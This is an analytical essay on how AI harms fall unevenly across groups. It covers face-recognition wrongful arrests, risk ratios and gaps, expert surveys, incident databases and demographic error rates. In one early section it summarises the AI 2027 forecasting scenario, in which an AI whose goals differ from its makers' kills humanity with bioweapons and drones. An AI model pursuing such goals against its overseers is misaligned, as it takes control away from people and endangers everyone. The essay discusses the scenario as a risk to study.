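# Differential Harm from AI: How AI Could Hurt Some Groups Far More Than Others

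## What differential harm means and how it differs from extinction

Differential harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm whose probability or severity differs greatly between groups of people. It can come from faulty systems, such as face recognition software that misidentifies members of one ethnic group more often than members of another, which can lead to wrongful arrests. Systems that work as intended can also cause it, for example by making investors in one country rich while clerks in another lose their jobs. Writers on AI risk often contrast differential harm with extinction risk, the probability that every human dies.

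In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car, tried to register it and learned that it was stolen. A sheriff's deputy ran the seller's image through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85 percent match. The buyer then picked Richardson out of a lineup. Police arrested Richardson at home, and he spent a month in jail in Charlotte and more than 50 days in a Florida jail, in a state he says he had never visited. His lawyer had time sheets that put him at work 400 miles away during the sale, and spent months trying to present them. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges, a year after the investigation began, Richardson had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*.

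The sheriff's office replied that face recognition was "one tool, but certainly not the only tool" behind the arrest. Prosecutors also cited the match before they dropped the case, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). The lineup was presumably another of the tools, but it deserves less weight because a mistaken face search often returns someone who looks like the suspect, and a witness may well pick that lookalike over a row of random faces. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, makes this point in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, that of Robert Dillon. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested this way.

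*AI 2027*, a scenario by the nonprofit forecasting group AI Futures Project, was written to make the danger of extinction concrete. In one of its two endings, companies and governments race ahead with AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers. By 2030 an AI system far beyond human ability is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few survivors in bunkers and on submarines. The forecasters have since lengthened their timelines. Their update, as reported in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, puts superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) at 2034 and gives no date for humanity's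 end.

Almost everything between these two cases could be differential harm, such as a fraud campaign against pensioners or an engineered disease that rich countries can treat and poor ones can't. Richardson's arrest alone could be bad luck. It becomes evidence of differential harm if the same mistake happens more often to people like him or hurts them more. The ACLU says tests have repeatedly found more false matches for people of color, women, older people and young people.

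### Harm, groups and the parts of a risk

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest", which Tan quotes in an essay on the levels of AI harm. The word "wrongful" narrows this definition. A translator whose clients switch to software suffers a setback, but it's far from obvious that anybody wronged her. To work out who loses from AI, we have to count her loss too, which requires a wider definition of harm as any setback to an interest.

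Smuha separates individual harm, suffered by an identifiable person, from collective harm, suffered by people with something in common. They may share a skin colour or a browsing habit that only an advertiser has noticed, so members may not know they belong to the group. Smuha treats collective harm as just the sum of what the members suffer. Societal harm, such as damage to elections or the rule of law, goes beyond that sum. Tan locates it in the ties between people. For example, two neighbours can come to distrust each other even though no system has done anything directly to either of them.

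The most useful vocabulary for explaining how risk works comes from the study of floods and earthquakes. *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide from PreventionWeb, describes risk as the result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability combining. A hazard is whatever can do the damage. Exposure means that people are in its way. Vulnerability covers the physical, social and economic traits that make the damage worse for those it reaches. This report also counts a poor ability to recover as part of vulnerability.

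In face recognition, the hazard is a false match. Exposure depends on whose photographs are in the database and how often police search it. Vulnerability depends on whether a person has savings, a lawyer and an employer who will hold their job open. Dillon's case is roughly comparable to Richardson's, since staff of the same sheriff's office ran the search that pointed to him. Dillon spent a night in jail, then borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. He lost income over months of prosecution, but by the ACLU's account he still has his home and family. Richardson was held for about three months. It is hard to tell from two cases how much of the difference came from what each man had to fall back on, and how much from extradition and the courts. But a count of false matches alone would treat the two men as equally harmed.

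### Scope and severity

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that separates the scope of a harm, or how many people it affects, from its severity, or how badly it affects each of them. Arguments about AI risk tend to conflate the two. Scope can be personal (one person), local (a region or a distinct group), global (all or much of humanity), trans-generational (lasting for many generations) or pan-generational (affecting nearly all the people who will ever live). Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Endurable harm is significant but leaves life worth having, while crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

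Some illustrative AI cases, leaving out the imperceptible ones:

| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Software wrongly refuses someone a loan | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian |
| Local | A failed control system snarls a city's traffic | An engineered disease kills most people in one region |
| Global | Fabricated images make news harder to trust everywhere | An engineered pandemic kills a large share of humanity |
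| Pan-generational | A prejudice of today persists in AI systems for good | Every human dies |

Richardson's case is personal in scope and falls somewhere between the two columns, depending on whether he gets his children back. Extinction is in the bottom right-hand corner. Differential harm has no cell of its own. It can occur in any row where some people are spared, and the scheme doesn't identify them.

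Grey and Segerie also sort risks into three levels. Individual and local risks already hurt thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. A public database lists more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Catastrophic risks affect around 10 percent of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Existential risks are those from which humanity never recovers its full potential.

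The middle level's threshold of ten percent of humanity, or more than 800 million people, is awkward to apply. An event that killed 50 million people in a single country would be far too big for the lowest level but, on a strict reading, too small for the middle one. Whether an event qualifies also depends on whether "affect" means kill. Grey and Segerie count the 1918 influenza as a catastrophe, though its 50 to 100 million deaths were well under a tenth of the people then alive. The term partial catastrophe avoids the threshold. It means an event that kills or ruins very many people while others survive intact or gain, so it describes the distribution of the damage as well as its scale.

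Existential risk is wider than extinction risk. Grey and Segerie include under it a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, and they quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, who in 2017 raised the possibility of "infinitely stable dictatorships". Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe. It would also be about the most extreme differential harm imaginable, because the dictator, and presumably a court and a police force, would live well under it.

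### One number for everyone

People who worry about extinction usually express the risk as a single number, which insiders call p(doom). It is a personal guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates returned to the news in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, gave a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within ten years if proper safeguards are lacking (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, 2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates from 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, up to 99.99 percent for the safety researcher Roman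 Yampolskiy. Hinton called all such figures wild guesses.

Nobody breaks these estimates down by country, income or age. For extinction itself there is no need to, because everyone dies and so everyone faces the same risk. In disaster terms, everyone is fully exposed and fully vulnerable. This condition is hard to meet. *AI 2027* has to use drones to reach people in bunkers and submarines, where exposure is low. Without the drones, some people would survive and the ending would be a partial catastrophe.

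Doom is also a looser word than extinction. Axios points out that some people use it to mean the death of everyone, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's figure is plainly about death. The same week, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Loss of control could leave billions of people alive, in conditions that might vary enormously. A p(doom) that covers such outcomes measures how likely the event is, but not how it would affect a farmer in Malawi or a minister in Beijing.

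The debate on existential risk from AI usually assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" all refer to the same entities, whatever those turn out to be. The philosopher Sauchelli makes this assumption explicit and considers whether some AIs might be among those entities. If they are, a future where only AIs survive might not always count as our extinction. A shared fate also suggests a shared interest, because if AI would "kill us all", everyone who wants to live has a reason to prevent it.

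Extinction would harm everyone, but the benefits of risking it are shared unevenly. A shareholder in an AI company and a clerk whose job the company automates face the same risk of extinction, but only the shareholder earns a return from it. A shared interest in avoiding extinction also doesn't guarantee that people will act together to prevent it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk moved respondents least in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the most power to mobilize them.

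### A probability and a severity for each group

A differential model replaces the single number with two for each group, one for how likely its members are to suffer the harm and one for how badly it would hurt them. Some groups will have a negative severity, meaning they gain. Grey and Segerie describe a cycle of this kind in surveillance. Governments buy AI tools that tighten their control. The companies that sell the tools earn revenue and collect data that they use to improve them, and the better tools attract more government money. The governments and companies both gain, while the people being watched are harmed. Because these groups don't share the same outcome, there is no reason to expect the winners to want what the losers want.

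The two models are compatible because they describe different possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that if it doesn't, it ruins 20 percent of the people in one group and 1 percent of those in another. A member of the harder-hit group then faces a 28 percent chance of death or ruin, and a member of the other about 11 percent. Extinction risk raises both figures but leaves a wide difference between them. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 percent can therefore still ask who would be harmed in the other 90 percent of cases.

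Even a scenario that ends in extinction may affect some groups more than others before then. In AI 2027, the hiring of new programmers nearly stops in the summer of 2027, while the stock market booms. America's allies are kept out of the loop, and for a time only officials and military leaders can talk to the most capable system. A ten-person committee decides for eight billion people when it votes 6 to 4 to keep using the AI that later dooms everyone. The forecasters don't describe these years as miserable. Workers who lose their jobs in 2028 are content because the AI manages the transition well and governments are generous. But power and income shift well before anyone dies, and they would have shifted even if the scenario had ended differently. In the alternative ending, humans keep control but still have to deal with the concentration of power in a few hands.

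### From biased systems to the extinction statement

In public debate about working AI systems, concern about uneven harm is older than concern about extinction. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that a risk score used in American courts wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph and found the most errors on darker-skinned women. Such work grew into the community known as AI ethics, which studies how AI in use harms people and groups. AI safety, a separate community with its own funders and conferences, focuses on misuse and on loss of control of capable systems.

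On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In a preamble to its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the center acknowledged that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI" and said it had kept the statement short to make the most severe ones easier to talk about.

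Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the next day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*. They wrote that existing systems were "already causing much more concentrated harm" and were sure to make inequality worse. They expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to become dangerous long before a rogue AI did. They also distrusted the industry leaders who had signed, because those leaders were best placed to gain wealth and power from the technology and the rules they proposed would entrench them.

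In this reply, Lazar and colleagues supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that no one could foresee. After the warnings of September 2026, that is hard to maintain about the people building the systems, whether or not their forecasts are right. The claim about concentrated harm never depended on that assumption and has to be judged on evidence about present systems.

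The main positions have been public since that summer. Signatories of the statement hold that preventing extinction should be among the world's top priorities. Lazar and colleagues want to prioritise harms that are already happening and build institutions that can handle later ones. The sceptical position, as in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is that extinction by a rogue AI is too hypothetical to steer public debate, though misuse of AI could kill on a massive scale. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

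## How to measure who bears the harm

To compare groups, researchers can put numbers on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Multiplied together, these give the expected harm for an average member of a group:

*expected harm = probability of the hazard × exposure × chance of injury once exposed × severity*

Exposure here is a share of the group, and the last two terms together make up vulnerability.

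### One faulty system, two groups

Suppose a government checks every benefit claim with faulty fraud-detection software that wrongly stops some people's payments. The software is already in use, so the probability of the hazard is 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Members who claim benefits (exposure) | 20%, or 180,000 | 60%, or 60,000 |
| Claimants who wrongly lose payments | 0.5%, or 900 | 2%, or 1,200 |
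| Risk for an average member | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Across the whole population, 2,100 people in a million lose their payments, an average risk of 0.21 percent. This is about double the risk in Group A and less than a fifth of the risk in Group B. A minister could truthfully say that the system fails about one person in 500 without revealing that most of the victims come from a tenth of the population.

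The risk ratio, which is Group B's probability of harm divided by the other group's, is 12 because members of Group B are three times as likely to claim benefits, and the software is four times as likely to make an error that harms them when they do. If engineers made the software equally accurate for both groups, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, the ratio would fall only to 3, because members of Group B would still be three times as likely to claim.

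A ratio does not show how common the harm is. The ratio would also be 12 if the software harmed one person in a million in Group A and 12 in a million in Group B. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the example, 99.9 percent of Group A and 98.8 percent of Group B come through unharmed, so members of Group B are 12 times as likely to lose their payments but only about 1 percent less likely to keep them. Both statements are correct, and people would probably choose the one that supports their case.

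The risk gap, one probability minus the other, is 1.1 percentage points. If Group B had the same risk as Group A, 100 of its members would lose their payments instead of 1,200, so the gap represents 1,100 more people losing their payments. But the gap doesn't show how large one group's risk is relative to the other's. It would be the same size if 50 percent of Group A and 51.1 percent of Group B lost their payments, and the main problem then would be the high risk to both groups.

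None of these figures includes severity. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment costs someone in Group A $500, because they have savings and get the money back within weeks, but costs someone in Group B $5,000, because they fall behind on the rent and lose their home. The expected loss is then 50 cents per member of Group A and $60 per member of Group B. The ratio between the groups rises from 12 to 120, even though the software makes the same number of mistakes.

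Expected harm does not distinguish a steady, low level of harm from a rare disaster. A system that is certain to ruin one in 1,000 members of a group has the same expected harm as an event with a one in 1,000 chance of ruining all of them. The second would be a partial catastrophe, and it might leave nobody in the group able to help the others recover. For large risks, it is therefore better to report the probability of the hazard separately from the harm it would cause.

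### Adding a risk that everyone shares

If everyone in both groups also has a 1 percent chance of dying in an extinction, independent of the software risk, a member of Group A avoids all harm only if humanity survives (99 percent) and the software does not affect their payments (99.9 percent). The chance of both is 98.9 percent, so the risk of at least one harm is 1.1 percent. The same calculation gives 2.19 percent for Group B. The last row below uses Hubinger's 10 percent.

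| Extinction risk | Group A | Group B | Risk ratio | Risk gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 1.20% | 12 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 2.19% | 2.0 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 10.09% | 11.08% | 1.1 | 0.99 |

Counting a death and a stopped payment as the same kind of event is crude, but the arithmetic would be the same if the software's mistakes were fatal. The ratio between the groups' risks falls sharply because the risk they share is much larger than the difference between them. The gap shrinks only slightly, by the share of cases in which no one is alive to lose a payment.

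Reporting only the ratio between two groups' risks can make a disparity look trivial when both totals include a large shared risk, even though the software still harms almost as many extra people in Group B. The gap between the groups' risks avoids this problem but leaves out the shared risk. A gap of 1.09 points, for example, doesn't show that everyone now faces a 1 percent chance of extinction. The clearest practice is to report each group's risk and list the shared part separately.

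### What 272 experts expect

No study seems to have filled in this formula for AI risks in general. The closest thing is a large survey of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

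The experts considered the five years to 2030. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Substantial harm could mean up to 99 deaths, and severe harm up to a million. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable but less tangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

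The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 under "business as usual", where nobody adds new measures against AI risks. AI with dangerous capabilities was highest at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and the centralization of power at 18 percent. Five risks stayed above 10 percent in a scenario with "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures: these three, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the 18 figures as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask the experts about that and the catastrophes would probably be correlated.

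The severity scale measures the amount of harm and largely leaves out how it is distributed. A $100 billion loss would cost about $12 per person if it were spread across everyone alive and would ruin a small country if it fell there, but the scale rates it as catastrophic either way. The scale does include "differential treatment" as one of ten kinds of harm, ranging from noticeable bias to systemic oppression at global scale. But a weapon that kills a million people gets the same rating whether the victims are scattered across the world or make up an entire people.

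The panel's vulnerability ratings are a closer measure of who gets hurt. Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability to include both exposure, meaning how much an actor interacts with or depends on AI, and how badly the actor would suffer. The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, got a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4. The companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data got 2 on most risks, with exceptions such as environmental harm and cyberattacks. By contrast, the panel assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and little to the people affected.

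This is useful evidence that experts see the harm and the duty to prevent it as falling on different parties. We can learn very little from it about how harm differs between groups of people, because the scores are for roles, such as "affected stakeholder," and not for groups such as women, pensioners, Kenyans or the poor. Richardson would count as an affected stakeholder, but so would the man who bought the stolen car and nearly everyone else in Florida. One expert on the panel ran into a version of this problem and asked for a category for the person who is denied a loan, separate from the bank that uses the AI.

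The probabilities are also opinions, and probably somewhat high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, some had nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they worked on. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths and the panel used one million, so the two sets of estimates aren't directly comparable. Some of the panel's averages come from few people. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the lack of transparency of AI systems.

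Of the 211 panelists who gave a region, 79 percent came from North America or Europe and two came from Africa. Experts probably notice the harms around them most, so a panel like this will know less about harm in places where few of its members live. The panelists' agreement doesn't settle much either. They agreed most often on who was extremely vulnerable, but the Delphi method shows people their colleagues' answers, and some may have changed their own to match.

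### What incident databases count

Incident databases look backwards, at harm that has already happened or that somebody alleges. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built mainly from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It added another 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted them by theme:

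| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
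| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Fraud also ranked first in an earlier classification of the same database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of 426 malicious-use incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems in the database was making deepfake videos (realistic fakes of real people).

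Sorting incidents by the type of harm people suffered, rather than by the type of event, changes which category is largest. Paligo's *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*, a software company's analysis of more than 1,400 entries in the database, sorts by harm and puts physical safety first at 20 percent and financial loss second at 16 percent. Atherton sorted by event, so a robotaxi crash and a chatbot's dangerous advice are in separate rows of Atherton's table, even though both could threaten someone's physical safety.

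It is harder to say which groups suffer most often, because Atherton doesn't count victims by group and there seems to be no reliable count elsewhere. The victims in the archive include women, schoolchildren, older people and migrants, but a handful of cases is too few to rank these groups. Students in Tasmania reportedly made pornographic images of their female classmates. A fake video of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly helped cheat an older person in Ontario out of nearly $1 million, and a Filipino domestic worker reportedly lost money to someone posing as the crown prince of Dubai.

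The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. On 5 December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, roughly 12 times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database had recorded by the end of July. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the OECD also includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

The monitor labels entries by the kind of people affected, but a study of differential harm would also need a rating of how serious each case was. The monitor's newest entry that day, about a South Korean high school student who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and AI, was labelled "children". A tally of AI's harms to children based only on these labels would count exam cheating the same as sexual abuse.

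Severity ratings are also unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ten incidents are very few, and the reports were often incomplete. Still, if two trained reviewers agree this little on how badly people were hurt, comparing average severity between groups would require far more careful data than news stories provide.

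### What newspapers choose to cover

Since the archives draw on the press, it matters what the press covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries. A language model summarized the harms described in each article and sorted them into seven categories. After filtering, 12,385 articles remained. An article could fall into several categories, so the shares overlap:

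| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The figures cover only what editors printed in English on websites without a paywall, so they don't show that Indians suffer less discrimination from AI than Israelis do. Such articles are a small part of the press in a country like India, where much of the public reads the news in other languages, and the researchers could retrieve the text of only 17.5 percent of the ones they found.

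Outlets also disagree about who the victims are. Among American outlets that a media-rating website places on the right, 36.1 percent of articles covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9 percent on the left. The articles on the right included complaints that chatbots are biased against conservatives, while those on the left included coverage of mortgage software that turns down applicants of color. Counting articles on discrimination without reading them would make the left and right appear to share a concern.

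*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Of these, 50.6 percent dealt with societal risks, mainly to the economy and politics. Discrimination and bias came up in 13 percent, and existential risk in 7.2 percent. African outlets wrote the most about societal risks and the least about existential ones. This is consistent with the idea that extinction is more of a preoccupation in rich countries. However, the sample contains nothing from Latin America, and it overlaps with that of the six-country study, so it isn't independent support.

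The sorting was also less reliable this time. The language model scored 0.60 against human labels, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for the six countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sensibly dropped the categories it handled badly. One was the structure of power, so the 27-country study can't show how often the press wrote about the concentration of power, which is one of the main ways AI could benefit a few people at the expense of the rest.

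### From counts to rates

A count of reported cases can mislead even when every case in it is real. In the benefits software example, journalists might report one in three cases in Group A but only one in 40 in Group B, perhaps because Group B's members speak another language or don't trust reporters. An archive would then hold 300 cases from Group A and 30 from Group B. Adjusted for population, Group B's risk would appear to be 0.9 times Group A's, when it is actually 12 times as high.

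Reporting bias can also make harm look concentrated where someone has searched for it. At least 15 of the 148 entries in Atherton's batch, including 14 of the 25 on political influence, concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton deliberately went back through local coverage that the foreign press had mostly missed. He warns that clusters like this don't measure how often harm occurs. His search preserved cases that would otherwise have been hard to find, and it suggests that many more might turn up if someone did the same in other small countries.

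Delays distort trends in a similar way. Police in Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly after a false face recognition match, but the case entered the database only in this 2026 batch. Shifts in media interest also distort trends. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others are losing it. A drop in reports of a harm may mean that the harm has declined, or only that editors have lost interest in it.

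Incident databases also lack denominators. Suppose that journalists reported every case, so that the archive held all 900 victims from Group A and all 1,200 from Group B. The raw counts give a ratio of 1.3. Dividing them by the number of people in each group gives a ratio of 12, and dividing them by the number of claimants gives 4. The ratio of 4 shows whether the software treats the claimants it checks equally, while the ratio of 12 shows which community ends up poorer. An incident database on its own can supply only the ratio of 1.3, which measures neither.

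The ACLU's count of 15 known wrongful arrests from police face searches in the United States proves that the harm occurs, but it doesn't give a rate for each group. Calculating that rate would also require the number of face searches police run on members of the group and the number of wrongful arrests that nobody has traced to a search.

The OECD divides its count of AI incidents by the total volume of AI news, which is a reasonable way to check whether incidents are rising simply because the press writes more about AI. Its monitor's page has described incidents as getting more attention but falling as a share of all AI news, whereas *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reports that the share is stable. Neither result measures the risk that anyone faces, because that would require dividing by the number of people or uses of a system.

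Small samples can make the ratio between groups unreliable even when the denominator is right. If researchers surveyed 1,000 members of each group about the benefits software, they would expect to find one victim in Group A and 12 in Group B. By chance they could find three in Group A, which would lower the ratio from 12 to 4. There is also a better than one in three chance that they would find none, and then the ratio can't be calculated. The difference between the two rates is steadier. If Group B still had 12 victims, it would be 0.9 percentage points with three victims in Group A and 1.2 with none. When the harm is rare, a large ratio may depend on one or two people, so a study should report the number of cases next to it.

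### When a disparity is AI's doing

Accurate risk estimates for every group would not show whether AI caused the differences between them. While rating AI that works less well for some groups, an expert on Saeri and colleagues' panel asked whether harm meant an absolute amount or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". Choosing one definition over the other can reverse the conclusion about a system.

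Measuring how much software adds to the gap in harm between groups requires knowing the error rates before it was introduced. Suppose that clerks used to check benefit claims by hand and wrongly stopped payments to 0.2 percent of Group A and 1.8 percent of Group B, and that software then cut these figures to 0.1 and 1.2 percent. The gap has narrowed from 1.6 to 1.1 points, and 600 members of Group B who would have lost their payments now keep them, even though the risk ratio has risen from 9 to 12, which on its own would suggest that the software is biased. If the clerks had instead wrongly stopped payments to only 0.1 percent of each group, software with the same error rates would be responsible for the entire 1.1-point gap.

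An AI system's effect on a group is the group's risk of harm with the system minus its risk without it. Nobody can observe both risks for the same people at the same time, so researchers have to estimate one of them. They could compare offices that adopted the software early with similar offices still waiting for it, or have clerks and the software judge the same claims separately. The second approach is cheaper but would miss any change in exposure, such as an increase in how many claims get checked. If clerks had time to check only one claim in ten and the software checks them all, the software could make fewer mistakes per check and still wrong more people.

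A disparity can also reflect differences that existed before AI. In the example, members of Group B claim benefits three times as often, presumably because they are poorer, a difference the software didn't cause. In a real dataset, the groups might also differ in age, health, language and location. AI may have widened the disparity, narrowed it or left it unchanged.

One entry in Atherton's roundup alleges that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs in May 2026 fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave. Such a disparity could be unlawful whatever its cause. But managers can also undervalue people who are away, so showing that the software caused the disparity would require working out whom Meta would have dismissed without it.

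## Systems that make more mistakes about some people

An AI system usually makes more mistakes about one group than another for one of three reasons: the developers had too few examples of the group, they trained the system to predict the wrong thing, or the system learned a prejudice from text and records people produced. These causes need different remedies. For example, collecting more data won't help a hospital whose software predicts medical bills when it should predict illness.

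### Too few faces to learn from

Face recognition software converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores any two photographs by how similar their numbers are. If the score passes a cutoff, the software reports a match. Developers train it on huge collections of photographs, adjusting it until pictures of the same person score high and pictures of different people score low.

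If few of the training photos show people from a particular group, the software learns little about telling members of that group apart. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 policy report from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the extreme example of software trained on pictures of only one Black person. The software would probably come to associate dark skin with that person, and would learn nothing about how Black faces differ from each other. In milder cases, it still rates strangers from the rarer group as more alike than they are. Because the same cutoff applies to everyone, more pairs of strangers from that group pass it by mistake.

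*FRTE Demographics*, a results page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this kind of under-representation as one possible cause of false matches, which occur even with excellent photographs. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend much more on image quality, and can happen when a camera underexposes dark skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, Gender Shades, made the problem famous with the easier task of guessing gender. They tested three commercial programs on 1,270 photographs of government officials from three African and three Nordic countries. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 percent, according to *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), while random guessing would be wrong about half the time. No program misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

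Microsoft, which made one of the programs, rebalanced its training photographs, and the program soon made far fewer mistakes about Black women. That is good evidence for the sparse-data explanation. It is less clear that skin colour was the feature that mattered. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes experiments in which skin type by itself made very little difference to how well software guessed gender.

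The best figures on facial recognition itself come from NIST, which compares over a billion pairs of photographs of different people. In its results from March 2025, the most accurate program wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. The Federation of American Scientists puts the ratio between these two error rates at 358.

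That ratio is noisy because it compares the extremes, and both rates come from narrow groups with less data. Averages over the ten best programs are steadier. On average, these programs made about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. Some of these gaps may come from differences between countries in cameras or in how many photographs are mislabelled. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, has said that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. His company sells the software, so I expect his estimate to be on the low side, but the NIST photographs aren't a sample of real customers.

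Whether the disparity is shrinking depends on the measure. Error rates in one NIST test fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, which narrows the gap between groups in percentage points. The ratios between groups' error rates have moved in both directions. Among eight companies that submitted at least four versions of their software, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing lowered the ratios for region, sex and age, while SenseTime's rose and the others had mixed results. Differences between groups are also falling in the newest software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Companies can probably reduce the disparity if they try, though none seems to have eliminated it.

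### From a false match to an arrest

When police compare a suspect's face with a whole database, the software has many more chances to be wrong than when a phone compares its owner's face with one stored photograph. Patrick Grother of NIST said a false positive in a database search "puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates".

Suppose a database contains 1,000 people of the suspect's own sex, age group and region, and the software compares the suspect with each of them separately, at the error rates above. The search would have about a 6 percent chance of producing any false match for the Eastern European man, and would produce about 20 false matches for the West African woman. These numbers are only an illustration, because real searches use other cutoffs and NIST warns that some search programs don't compare the suspect with each person separately. But the make-up of the database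 matters, because a group that police have arrested more often fills more of a mugshot collection, so its innocent members have more lookalikes to be confused with.

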